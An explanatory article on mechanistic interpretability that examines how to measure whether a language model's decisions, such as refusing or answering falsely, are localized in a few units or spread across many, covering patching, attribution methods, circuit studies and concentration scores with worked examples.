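# Measuring how localized or distributed a language model's decisions are

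## What it means for a decision to be localized

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of its outputs amount to decisions, such as whether to help with a dangerous request or refuse, or whether to give a false answer to a question when it has the right one. Researchers call a decision localized when a few parts of the network account for most of it, and distributed when many parts each contribute a little.

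Whether a decision looks localized depends largely on what counts as a part of the network. The parts can be layers, components within layers, or single neurons, and the same decision can look localized under one choice and distributed under another.

The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists distributed computation among the reasons large models take so much time and money to analyze. It adds that an analyst who finds one pathway behind a behavior often cannot tell whether others contribute.

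### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's chat models are transformers, which start by converting each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel because the stream does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another by reading from it and adding to it.

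Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens. For every position in the text, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) handles each position alone. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the stream's size. After $L$ layers the stream at a given position is

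$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r} a_{\ell,r} + m_\ell\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_{\ell,r}$ is the output of head $r$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. A last matrix turns $h_L$ into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Higher logits mean higher probabilities.

Suppose a decision is determined by the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". Because the last matrix is linear, that difference is a sum with one term per component, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalization. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue on these grounds in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that logit differences are a natural unit for measuring what a component does. But each term measures only what its component adds directly to the difference, so an early head that supplies information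 to later heads can score zero even when the whole decision depends on it.

Heads and MLP blocks are fairly coarse units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 of them in Google's small Gemma 2 2B model and 1,188 in Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. Neurons, the numbers in the middle of an MLP block, are much finer units, and the models in the study have between 229,376 and 350,208 of them. A drawback of neurons is that many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions.

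For this reason many researchers work with directions. A direction is a fixed weighting of all the coordinates of an activation (the numbers a unit produces on a given input), and the activation's projection onto it measures how strongly the direction is present. Directions suit the residual stream especially well because its individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. To find many useful directions at once, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. The directions in this dictionary are called learned features.

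*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, distinguishes components, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about which variables the model uses. To claim that a feature carries a decision, one must therefore also assume that the dictionary has identified something the model uses.

### Ablation, patching and attribution

Ablation means replacing a unit's activation with an uninformative value and measuring the change in the decision metric, the single number that stands for the decision. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average over a dataset, or its value on some other input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the usual objection to zeros and averages, which is that both can put the network in a state far from any that real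 inputs produce, and this unusual state may cause some of the damage. Ablation also doesn't show which information in an activation the decision depends on. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations carry information about the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that removing an activation that matters for any of these hurts the answer.

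Activation patching narrows the question by using two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one unit with its saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that unit carries information about the landmark. Using activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify units that track the language. Patching can be done in two directions. Noising, which is also a form of ablation, puts a value from the altered prompt into the original run to see what breaks the behavior. Denoising puts an original value into the altered run to see what restores it. Both test only the difference between the two prompts, so they don't detect units that handle what the prompts share.

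Exact patching needs a separate run for every unit and every prompt, which is hopeless for 300,000 neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It takes the gradient of the decision metric $M$ with respect to each activation $a$, which is the rate at which the metric would change if the activation moved slightly, and multiplies it by the difference between the two prompts:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

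According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), attribution patching needs only one backward pass per prompt, however many units there are, but it approximates a curved function with a straight line. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to nonlinearities downstream of the patched unit. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the unit, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting the unit alone does not show whether its score is trustworthy. Errors can also hide important units entirely. For example, *AtP* (2024) reports that when a head already puts nearly all its attention in one place, the gradient there is close to zero and the estimate can miss a real effect.

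### Four questions inside "where is it?"

Someone who asks where a model makes a decision may want to know any of four things:

- which units compute it
- how many dimensions of activation space carry it
- which weights store it
- at which token the model makes it

A circuit is a subset of units and connections said to carry out a behavior, and a made-up one from Heimersheim and Nanda shows all four kinds of localization at once. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The computation uses two units, and the answer forms at the token "Peace". The neuron adds to the stream along a single direction. Its weights store the association, and the head's weights do the copying.

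In this toy example every answer is small, but in real models some answers can be small while others are large. For example, a decision could occupy one dimension but be spread over a hundred components, each adding a little along the same direction. Removing any one component would then change almost nothing, while removing the direction would eliminate the behavior. This matters for refusal, because researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a model toward or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction is not necessarily the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

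Where a decision is localized can also differ between activations and weights. Denoising the "Prize" neuron alone restores the right completion, because the saved value already reflects everything the earlier head did. Patching therefore shows that the decision passes through a unit, but not that the unit's own weights hold the relevant knowledge. For this reason, *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes analysis in activation space from analysis in parameter space, using heads and MLP neurons as the units for both.

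The question of which token positions matter to a decision is easy to overlook because the model uses the same weights at every position. Ablating a head across the whole text cannot show whether the head mattered at the end of the user's request or three words into the reply. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-discovery methods explain the production of one specific token. Such methods are poorly suited to explaining a lie that takes a paragraph to tell.

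### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Once an experimenter has a candidate set of units $S$, three tests apply. The set is necessary if removing it breaks the behavior, sufficient if it produces the behavior alone, and specific if removing it spares other behaviors. Barez and colleagues turn these into scores. Write $M$ for the average decision metric in the intact model, $M_{-S}$ for its value with $S$ ablated, and $M_{S}$ for its value with everything except $S$ ablated. Then

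$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{S}}{M}$$

Specificity is the size of the ablation's effect on the target behavior divided by the sum of the sizes of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviors. For example, if removing five heads lowers the metric from 4 to 1, their necessity is 0.75. If the metric is 2 when everything except those heads is removed, their sufficiency is 0.5. If removing the heads also changes two control behaviors by half a point each, their specificity is 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75.

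In some experiments, sufficiency means only that denoising a component restores the behavior. The "Prize" neuron is sufficient in this looser sense but not in the stricter one, because it never receives "Nobel" when the head is ablated.

Removing any large enough piece of a network does harm, so a test of whether a piece is necessary requires a matched control, which is a random set of the same number and kind of units, removed in the same way. Li and Subramani subtract the control's effect in their measure. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. Most circuits made of heads and MLP blocks passed the necessity test but failed on specificity, which compares how much accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated with how much it loses when another task's circuit is ablated. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points under one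 gradient-based scoring method and 5.4 points under a second method. For circuits of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

Neuron circuits had the opposite weakness, varying widely between examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% or 89% for components, depending on the scoring method. So an experimenter who measures components may find a stable location that the task shares with other tasks, while one who measures neurons may find a location that is specific to the task but changes from example to example.

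### Distributed and redundant decisions

A small effect from ablating one unit can mean that the decision is distributed, or that it is redundant, with several units each able to do the same job. Three toy decisions show the difference. In the first, ten units each supply a tenth of the metric. In the second, two units feed an OR, so either one is enough. In the third, two units feed an AND, so the decision needs both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements ADDER, OR and AND gates.

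| Toy decision | Lost when one unit goes | Lost when two go | Regained when one unit returns after all are off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ten units | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Two units joined by OR | nothing | everything | everything |
| Two units joined by AND | everything | everything | nothing |

The losses from single ablations add up to 100% for the sum, 0% for the OR and 200% for the AND. The individual scores can be read as shares of a whole only for the sum. In the OR case every unit looks irrelevant, although two units account for the entire decision and it is as localized as the AND. Redundancy is therefore a separate property from the number of units involved. Single ablations cannot measure it, but ablating units together or restoring one unit at a time can. Gradient-based estimates that start from the intact run also miss it, because when both OR units are active, a small change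 to either does not change the output. Chen and colleagues conclude that such estimates detect none of an OR gate's connections.

They also looked for the three patterns in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They sorted connections into gates by comparing what noising and denoising each found, then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the output moved. Removing two connections of an AND gate moved the output about as far as removing one, while removing two connections of an ADDER gate moved it much further than removing one. Removing one connection of an OR gate had little effect, but this partly follows from the definition, since a connection counted as OR only if noising had missed it. The OR gates almost always joined components with the same function,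 while the AND gates usually joined components with different ones, which is more telling. Real models also contain backup heads, which take over when another head fails.

### Why it matters whether a decision is localized

A localized decision may be easier to inspect, because there are fewer units to read. It may also be easier to change without affecting the rest of the model, and easier to damage, because losing a few units would destroy it. These are hypotheses, and each can fail. The OR pair occupies two units and survives the loss of either. Inspection gets harder when the few units involved serve many purposes. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components common to the circuits of all six tasks, 14 of them MLP blocks. An edit to one of those could affect much more than its target.

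*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) directly tests the link between location and ease of change. In the usual argument for this link, as the paper describes it, researchers pick a candidate location, record the activations there, edit them, and count a suitable change in behavior as evidence that the location is responsible. Wang and Veitch applied this method to truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they trained a probe (a simple classifier) on each head's activations and kept the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Shifting those heads' activations along the true-versus-false direction made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads had far less effect, so the evidence initially favored localization.

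They then replaced the simple shift with an edit optimized by training. At the 16 chosen heads, this edit worked about as well as one trained without any restriction to particular heads, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five could match the unrestricted result, and none of the five had scored well on the probe. This is one behavior in one fairly small model, and an optimized edit may add a new mechanism where a simple shift would only have adjusted an existing one. Still, the result shows that a successful edit at some location is not enough to conclude that the decision is made there, because a behavior can be easy to change from places that have no special connection to it.

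## Choosing the decision, the units and the comparison input

Before locating a model's decision, a researcher chooses a number to represent the decision, an input to compare against, and the units into which to divide the model. Changing any of these choices can move the apparent location or change its size by a factor of a hundred.

### The decision metric

When a decision comes down to two tokens, the usual metric is the logit difference between them. Refusals can open in several ways, so researchers often list tokens that begin a refusal and add up their probabilities at the first position of the answer. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), a paper on detecting boilerplate replies, describes this sum as an efficient proxy, because it takes one pass through the model and no full answer. Its drawback is that someone has to write the list by hand. If $p_R$ is the sum, the log-odds of refusing are

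$$M = \log \frac{p_R}{1 - p_R}$$

Log-odds are preferable to raw probability because most components have roughly additive effects on logits. Probability is exponential in the logits, which, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks them elsewhere. For example, a head that always adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing raises the probability of refusal from 27% to 73% if the log-odds start at −1, but only from 0.2% to 1.8% if they start at −6. A researcher who measured probability would call the same head decisive in the first case and irrelevant in the second. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against an answer, since the probability of an already unlikely answer has little room to fall.

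The choice of metric can change where a behavior seems to happen. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a test in which experimenters patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. A ratio measuring how concentrated the effect was on the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 with probability as the metric and 1.22 with logit difference. With another method of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

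A metric read at the first token misses anything the model decides later. In a rare check of how much this matters, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would begin with "I can't" against labels for 11,000 complete answers. About 88% of refusals began with that phrase. On a balanced sample, the metric scored a refusal above a non-refusal 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The metric is good enough for a first search, but a component that controls it might control only the phrase "I can't".

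The problem is worse for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracks how possible opening tokens rank across the layers of such models. The last layers favor openers like "Okay" and "Alright" and suppress "Sorry" whether or not the model goes on to refuse, so the first token reveals little about the decision.

The alternative is to have the model answer several times and count the refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cut the reasoning after each sentence, had the model complete it ten times from there, and scored the results to find where in the reasoning a refusal takes shape. Counting also catches refusals that contain no refusal phrase. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) found that a Qwen model asked about Chinese politics sometimes replied with state-aligned text or changed the subject.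 The paper generated five answers per prompt and had a second model judge whether each was a refusal.

Sampled rates are noisy, however. If a model refuses half the time, a rate based on ten answers has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Suppose one component contributes two points to the refusal rate, as might be typical in a distributed decision. Measuring its effect with a standard error of one point would take about 5,000 answers with the component intact and 5,000 with it ablated. A count of refusals also has no gradient, so attribution patching can't use it directly. So it makes sense to rank units by log-odds and then check the highest-ranked ones, as a group, against sampled answers. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly recommend using several metrics, at least one of them continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

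### The comparison input

Patching detects only what differs between two prompts, so the second prompt determines which decision the experiment is about. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". In a multiple-choice question, for example, a model has to work out which option is right and which letter belongs to it. The paper's experiments use one contrast that swaps the letter of the correct answer and another that swaps its content, and the two can identify different parts of the model.

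The same ambiguity affects the earlier task about Mary, John and the drink, which researchers call indirect object identification. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) note that different heads can look necessary depending on whether the contrast swaps the two names or alters the sentence template. We cannot tell from the model's behavior alone whether the difference reflects its mechanism or just what each contrast leaves unchanged.

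A circuit can cover less of a task than the task's name implies. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for science exam questions by reordering the answer options, which changes the correct letter but not the question. A unit that behaves identically under both orders gets a score of zero. The resulting circuit is therefore weighted toward units that track the correct answer's position, and may leave out much of what the model uses to understand the science.

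To study refusal, one could compare "How do I kill my neighbor?" with "How do I bake bread?" But the prompts differ in topic, vocabulary, harmfulness and whether the model refuses, and patching would pick up units that respond to any of these. Replacing the second prompt with "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" reduces the difference in vocabulary, but the prompts still differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Separating the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse would require harmful requests that the model answers, or harmless ones that it refuses. García-Ferrero and colleagues have a similar problem. Their refused prompts were mostly about sensitive political topics, while the answered ones included arithmetic, code and ordinary conversation, so a direction that separates the two groups could partly track political content.

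Researchers can keep results comparable by fixing the contrasts in advance. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does this for every example, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), so all entrants study the same decision, though it may not be the one a reader has in mind. When there is no natural pair, researchers can compare each activation with zero, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tried in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. A unit then gets credit for everything it contributes to the metric, including effects that a well-chosen contrast would have canceled out.

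### One direction, thousands of neurons

Suppose a decision depends on a single direction that has equal weight on 4,096 neurons. Write the direction as $u = \frac{1}{64}(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, which has length one, and let the decision metric be the projection of the activations $h$ onto it:

$$M = u \cdot h = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{4096} h_i$$

If the activations lie along $u$, each neuron supplies 1/4,096 of the metric, so ablating one removes about 0.02%. The decision is therefore about as distributed across neurons as it could be. But it occupies only one dimension, and removing that dimension removes all of it. If we rotated the axes so that the first one pointed along $u$, the decision would sit entirely in one coordinate, even though the model had not changed. Concentration scores such as entropy and the participation ratio also depend on the basis, which is the set of axes used to describe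 the activations.

García-Ferrero and colleagues overlook this in their own analysis. They computed a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior) for refusal in Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. At layer 42, where the vector tracked refusal best, its ten largest entries held only 1.9% of its total magnitude. They concluded that refusal is spread over many dimensions "rather than concentrated in a single direction".

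That doesn't follow, because a single vector spans one dimension however many of its entries are nonzero, just as $u$ does. Showing that refusal takes up more dimensions would require finding several independent directions that each matter. A dense vector is also unsurprising here, because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. This model's stream has 2,048 coordinates, and in a random direction in a space of that size, the ten largest entries hold about 1.9% of the total absolute magnitude. The reported figure is what one would expect from a direction unrelated to the coordinate axes, and it isn't evidence either way about the number of dimensions.

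The neurons in an MLP block form what researchers call a privileged basis. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the basis would change what the block computes. Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output in Llama 3.1 8B, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"). The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller, even though only one matrix multiplication separates the two descriptions. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. An analyst who looked only at MLP outputs would have called the same behavior far more distributed.

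### Components and neurons across six tasks

Li and Subramani's study is the most systematic comparison of units so far. Its six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and the easy and hard subsets of a collection of science exam questions. Its five models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

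For each of 1,000 examples $i$ of a task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To test necessity, they set the units in $S$ to zero and measured accuracy on 200 fresh examples. They then did the same to a matched control $S'$ from outside $S$. Writing $\text{acc}(S)$ for accuracy with $S$ ablated and $\text{acc}(\varnothing)$ for the intact model's accuracy,

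$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(S') - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

For example, if a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the control units and 35% without the circuit, the necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from removing its own circuit than from removing another task's.

They scored units with two methods related to attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, while RelP computes the gradient through a version of the model whose nonlinear steps are replaced with linear ones. In the table, reuse is a median and the other figures are averages.

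| Units | Scoring method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The main conclusions also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. But the component results depend partly on how coarse a unit an MLP block is. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and under EAP-IG the average example's circuit contained between 20 and 24 of them, whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for addition contained all 28. Circuits that include most of a model's MLP blocks are bound to overlap, and ablating any of these circuits will damage performance on every task. RelP picked more heads, but ablating its component circuits did little more harm than the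 controls, so there was little damage to compare across tasks. Addition was a partial exception, since removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

The disagreement between the two scoring methods is perhaps more worrying. For a given task, only 23% of the components found by either method were found by both, an overlap of 0.23. Under EAP-IG alone, the component circuits of two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so switching the scoring method changed a circuit more than switching the task did. For neurons, the overlap between methods was 0.16.

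None of the tasks involved refusing or lying, and all of them end in a short answer. The models have at most about 4 billion parameters, and larger models may have the capacity for circuits that are both stable and specific.

### The search for better units

An ideal unit would recur across examples of a task and play little part in other tasks. Neither components nor neurons do both, so researchers have looked for better units in the activations, in models trained to be simple, and in the weights.

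Sparse autoencoder features are the best-known attempt. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with them on Gemma 2 2B. The average task circuit had 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons, and was about as necessary and specific as the neuron circuit. Some of this tenfold difference comes from how they selected the units. They took the top 10% of neurons from the whole model, but the top 10% of features from only those whose activation differed between the two prompts. Reuse averaged 17% for features and 9% for neurons, both far below the figure for components. The features also left up to 53% of the variance in a layer's activations unexplained, and Li and Subramani kept that remainder in place during ablations. Arora and colleagues compared how large the circuits had to be to reproduce a behavior equally well, and found that neurons did about as well as features.

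A result from Li and Subramani suggests why fine units vary so much. In indirect object identification, ablating the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They infer that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. If refusal worked like this, the units common to all refusals might reflect the chat format more than the decision to refuse.

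A second approach is to train a model whose units are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which as few as one in a thousand weights are nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could perform the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models that predict text equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or a single channel that reads from or writes to the stream. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that many of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

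These results show that how localized a behavior is depends on training as well as on the task, but they don't show that the dense models people use contain a small circuit. Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and their method for linking a sparse model to an existing dense one is preliminary. Results from sparse models also still depend on the analyst's choices. Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero, both trained to write steps of formal proofs. The two seemed to share many important heads when a fixed rule picked the top ten, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

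The third approach divides up the weights. A parameter subcomponent is a simple matrix, the product of one column vector and one row vector, and a weight matrix $W$ is approximately a sum of them:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. They are trained so that as few as possible matter on any given input. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the idea to GPT-2 small on two sentences about which sports Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. They found 96 active subcomponents in total, and suppressing just one or two made the model much less likely to name the right sport. They warn against comparing that count with the sizes of other circuits, because an attention head with no active subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly.

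*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed a whole small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token position. Many of those in the attention layers span several heads. For example, a single pair makes several heads in the same layer attend to the tokens just before the current one. This is a real-network case of the earlier example of $u$, a single mechanism in terms of weights that is distributed across heads. However, the decomposition is far from exact. When the model ran on only the subcomponents that supposedly mattered, it predicted text only about as well as the original had after a tenth of its training.

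Bushnaq and colleagues also show how much a circuit's size depends on the strictness of the test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. If the circuit only has to predict "her" with everything else switched off, six subcomponents are enough, and they raise the probability to 0.895. A stricter test switches the remaining subcomponents partly back on, in whatever combination does the most damage. Under that test, the probability with the six falls below 0.0005, because they don't suppress the parts of the model that favor other words. A circuit chosen to withstand this interference needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability dropped to 0.443.

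## Scoring how concentrated the contributions are

After choosing a decision metric, a comparison input and a set of units, a researcher scores each unit's contribution and then summarizes the thousands of scores in one number that measures concentration. Either step can make a decision look more or less distributed than it is.

### Scores from gradients

Attribution patching scores a unit by multiplying the gradient of the decision metric by the change in the unit's activation between the two prompts. A negative score means patching would lower the metric, so the unit supports the decision on the original prompt.

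Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections instead of units. An edge runs from a unit $u$ to a later unit $v$ that reads what $u$ wrote. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when the units are heads and MLP blocks. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts and $x_v$ is the input to $v$, the score is

$$s_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_{x_v} M$$

The first factor is the change in $u$'s output, and the second is the metric's sensitivity to $v$'s input. Computing both factors for every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

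Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared these scores with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak match ($R^2$ of 0.27). Yet across three tasks, ranking edges by their scores was better overall than an automated search based on exact patching at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. A good ranking is enough to find a circuit, but concentration also depends on the sizes of the scores.

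One source of error is a flat gradient. Suppose the metric is $M = \min(a, 1)$, where $a$ is a unit's activation, with $a = 2$ on the original prompt and $a = 0$ on the altered one. Patching lowers the metric by 1, but the gradient at $a = 2$ is zero, so the score is zero too. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this problem with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, $e$ and $e'$, in $m$ steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

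$$s^{\text{IG}}_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_v} M\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big)$$

In the toy case, if the activation moves in proportion to the embeddings, five steps put it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the score is −0.8, close to the true −1. Hanna and colleagues also used five steps on GPT-2 small, where EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as plain EAP's on all six of their tasks.

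Gradients can also count a contribution twice, because attention multiplies a query by a key and the model computes both from the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5. The query is 12 and the key is 15, so their product is 180, and setting the input to zero removes 180. The gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the full 180 once through the query and again through the key. Edin and colleagues correct this by dividing the gradient by the number of factors. Even without such errors, different attribution methods can select largely different units, as EAP-IG and RelP did in Li and Subramani's experiments.

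### Summarizing the scores

The usual summaries start by converting the scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ into shares, $p_i = |s_i| / \sum_j |s_j|$. This treats the contributions as parts of a whole, which is accurate only if they add up, unlike the OR and AND arrangements described earlier. The common measures are then:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad \tilde{H} = \frac{H}{\log_2 n}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = 2^{H}$$

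$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad G = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,p_{(i)} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

$H$ is the entropy in bits, $\tilde{H}$ is the normalized entropy, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of units, the number of units with equal shares that would have the same entropy. PR is the participation ratio, which researchers also apply to variances to count dimensions of activation space. $G$ is the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, and $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest share. A simpler measure is the number of top-ranked units needed to reach a fixed fraction of the total, such as 80%.

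Take eight units with shares of 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02.

| Measure | These eight units | Eight equal units | One unit does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.21 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Normalized entropy | 0.74 | 1 | 0 |
| Effective number | 4.6 | 8 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.55 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Units needed for 80% | 3 | 7 | 1 |

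The effective number and the participation ratio weight small shares differently. The five smallest units hold 20% of the total and contribute 41% of the entropy, but only 3% of the sum of squares, because squaring shrinks small shares more than large ones. The participation ratio therefore depends mostly on the largest units. The 80% count doesn't reflect how the total is divided among the top three units. It would still be three if their shares were nearly equal.

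The measures can differ on which of two decisions is more concentrated. Suppose a model has 101 units. In decision A, one unit supplies 50% of the total contribution and the other 100 supply 0.5% each. In decision B, ten units supply 10% each and the rest supply nothing.

| Measure | Decision A | Decision B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 20 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 10 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.49 | 0.90 |
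| Units needed for 80% | 61 | 8 |

A is more concentrated by the participation ratio, but B is more concentrated by every other measure in the table. The participation ratio is more useful for checking whether a single unit dominates, while the 80% count is better for judging whether reading a few units would explain most of the decision.

Errors in the scores carry over into the summaries. For example, if the gradient double-counted the largest of the eight units, the effective number would fall from 4.6 to 3.3.

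Normalized entropy and the Gini coefficient also depend on how many idle units, which contribute nothing, the researcher includes. Adding eight idle units to the original eight lowers the normalized entropy from 0.74 to 0.55 and raises the Gini coefficient from 0.55 to 0.77, while the other measures stay the same. This makes fixed thresholds risky. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided GPT-2 small's residual stream into subspaces and measured how concentrated the effects of patching them were. They considered a Gini coefficient above 0.6 satisfactory, and the eight-unit example would pass that threshold only with the idle units included.

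Huang and Hahn computed the coefficient in several ways because their subspaces also differ in size. In the task about Mary and John, the coefficient was 0.63 for the effects of changing the repeated name's position and 0.50 for the effects of changing the name itself. Dividing each effect by its subspace's variance reversed the order, giving 0.38 for the position and 0.79 for the name.

A concentration score may have no natural threshold. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) used entropy and two similarity measures to judge whether a learned feature promotes a few related tokens or many unrelated ones. None of the three measures had an obvious cutoff, so the paper used the median at one layer of each model as the cutoff.

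### Splitting units and averaging prompts

Suppose a researcher describes each of the eight units as two identical halves. The model hasn't changed, but the entropy rises by one bit, from 2.21 to 3.21. The effective number, the participation ratio and the number of units needed for 80% all double. The normalized entropy rises from 0.74 to 0.80, and only the Gini coefficient stays the same. Differences in raw counts between two models, or between heads and neurons, therefore partly reflect how finely the researcher divided them.

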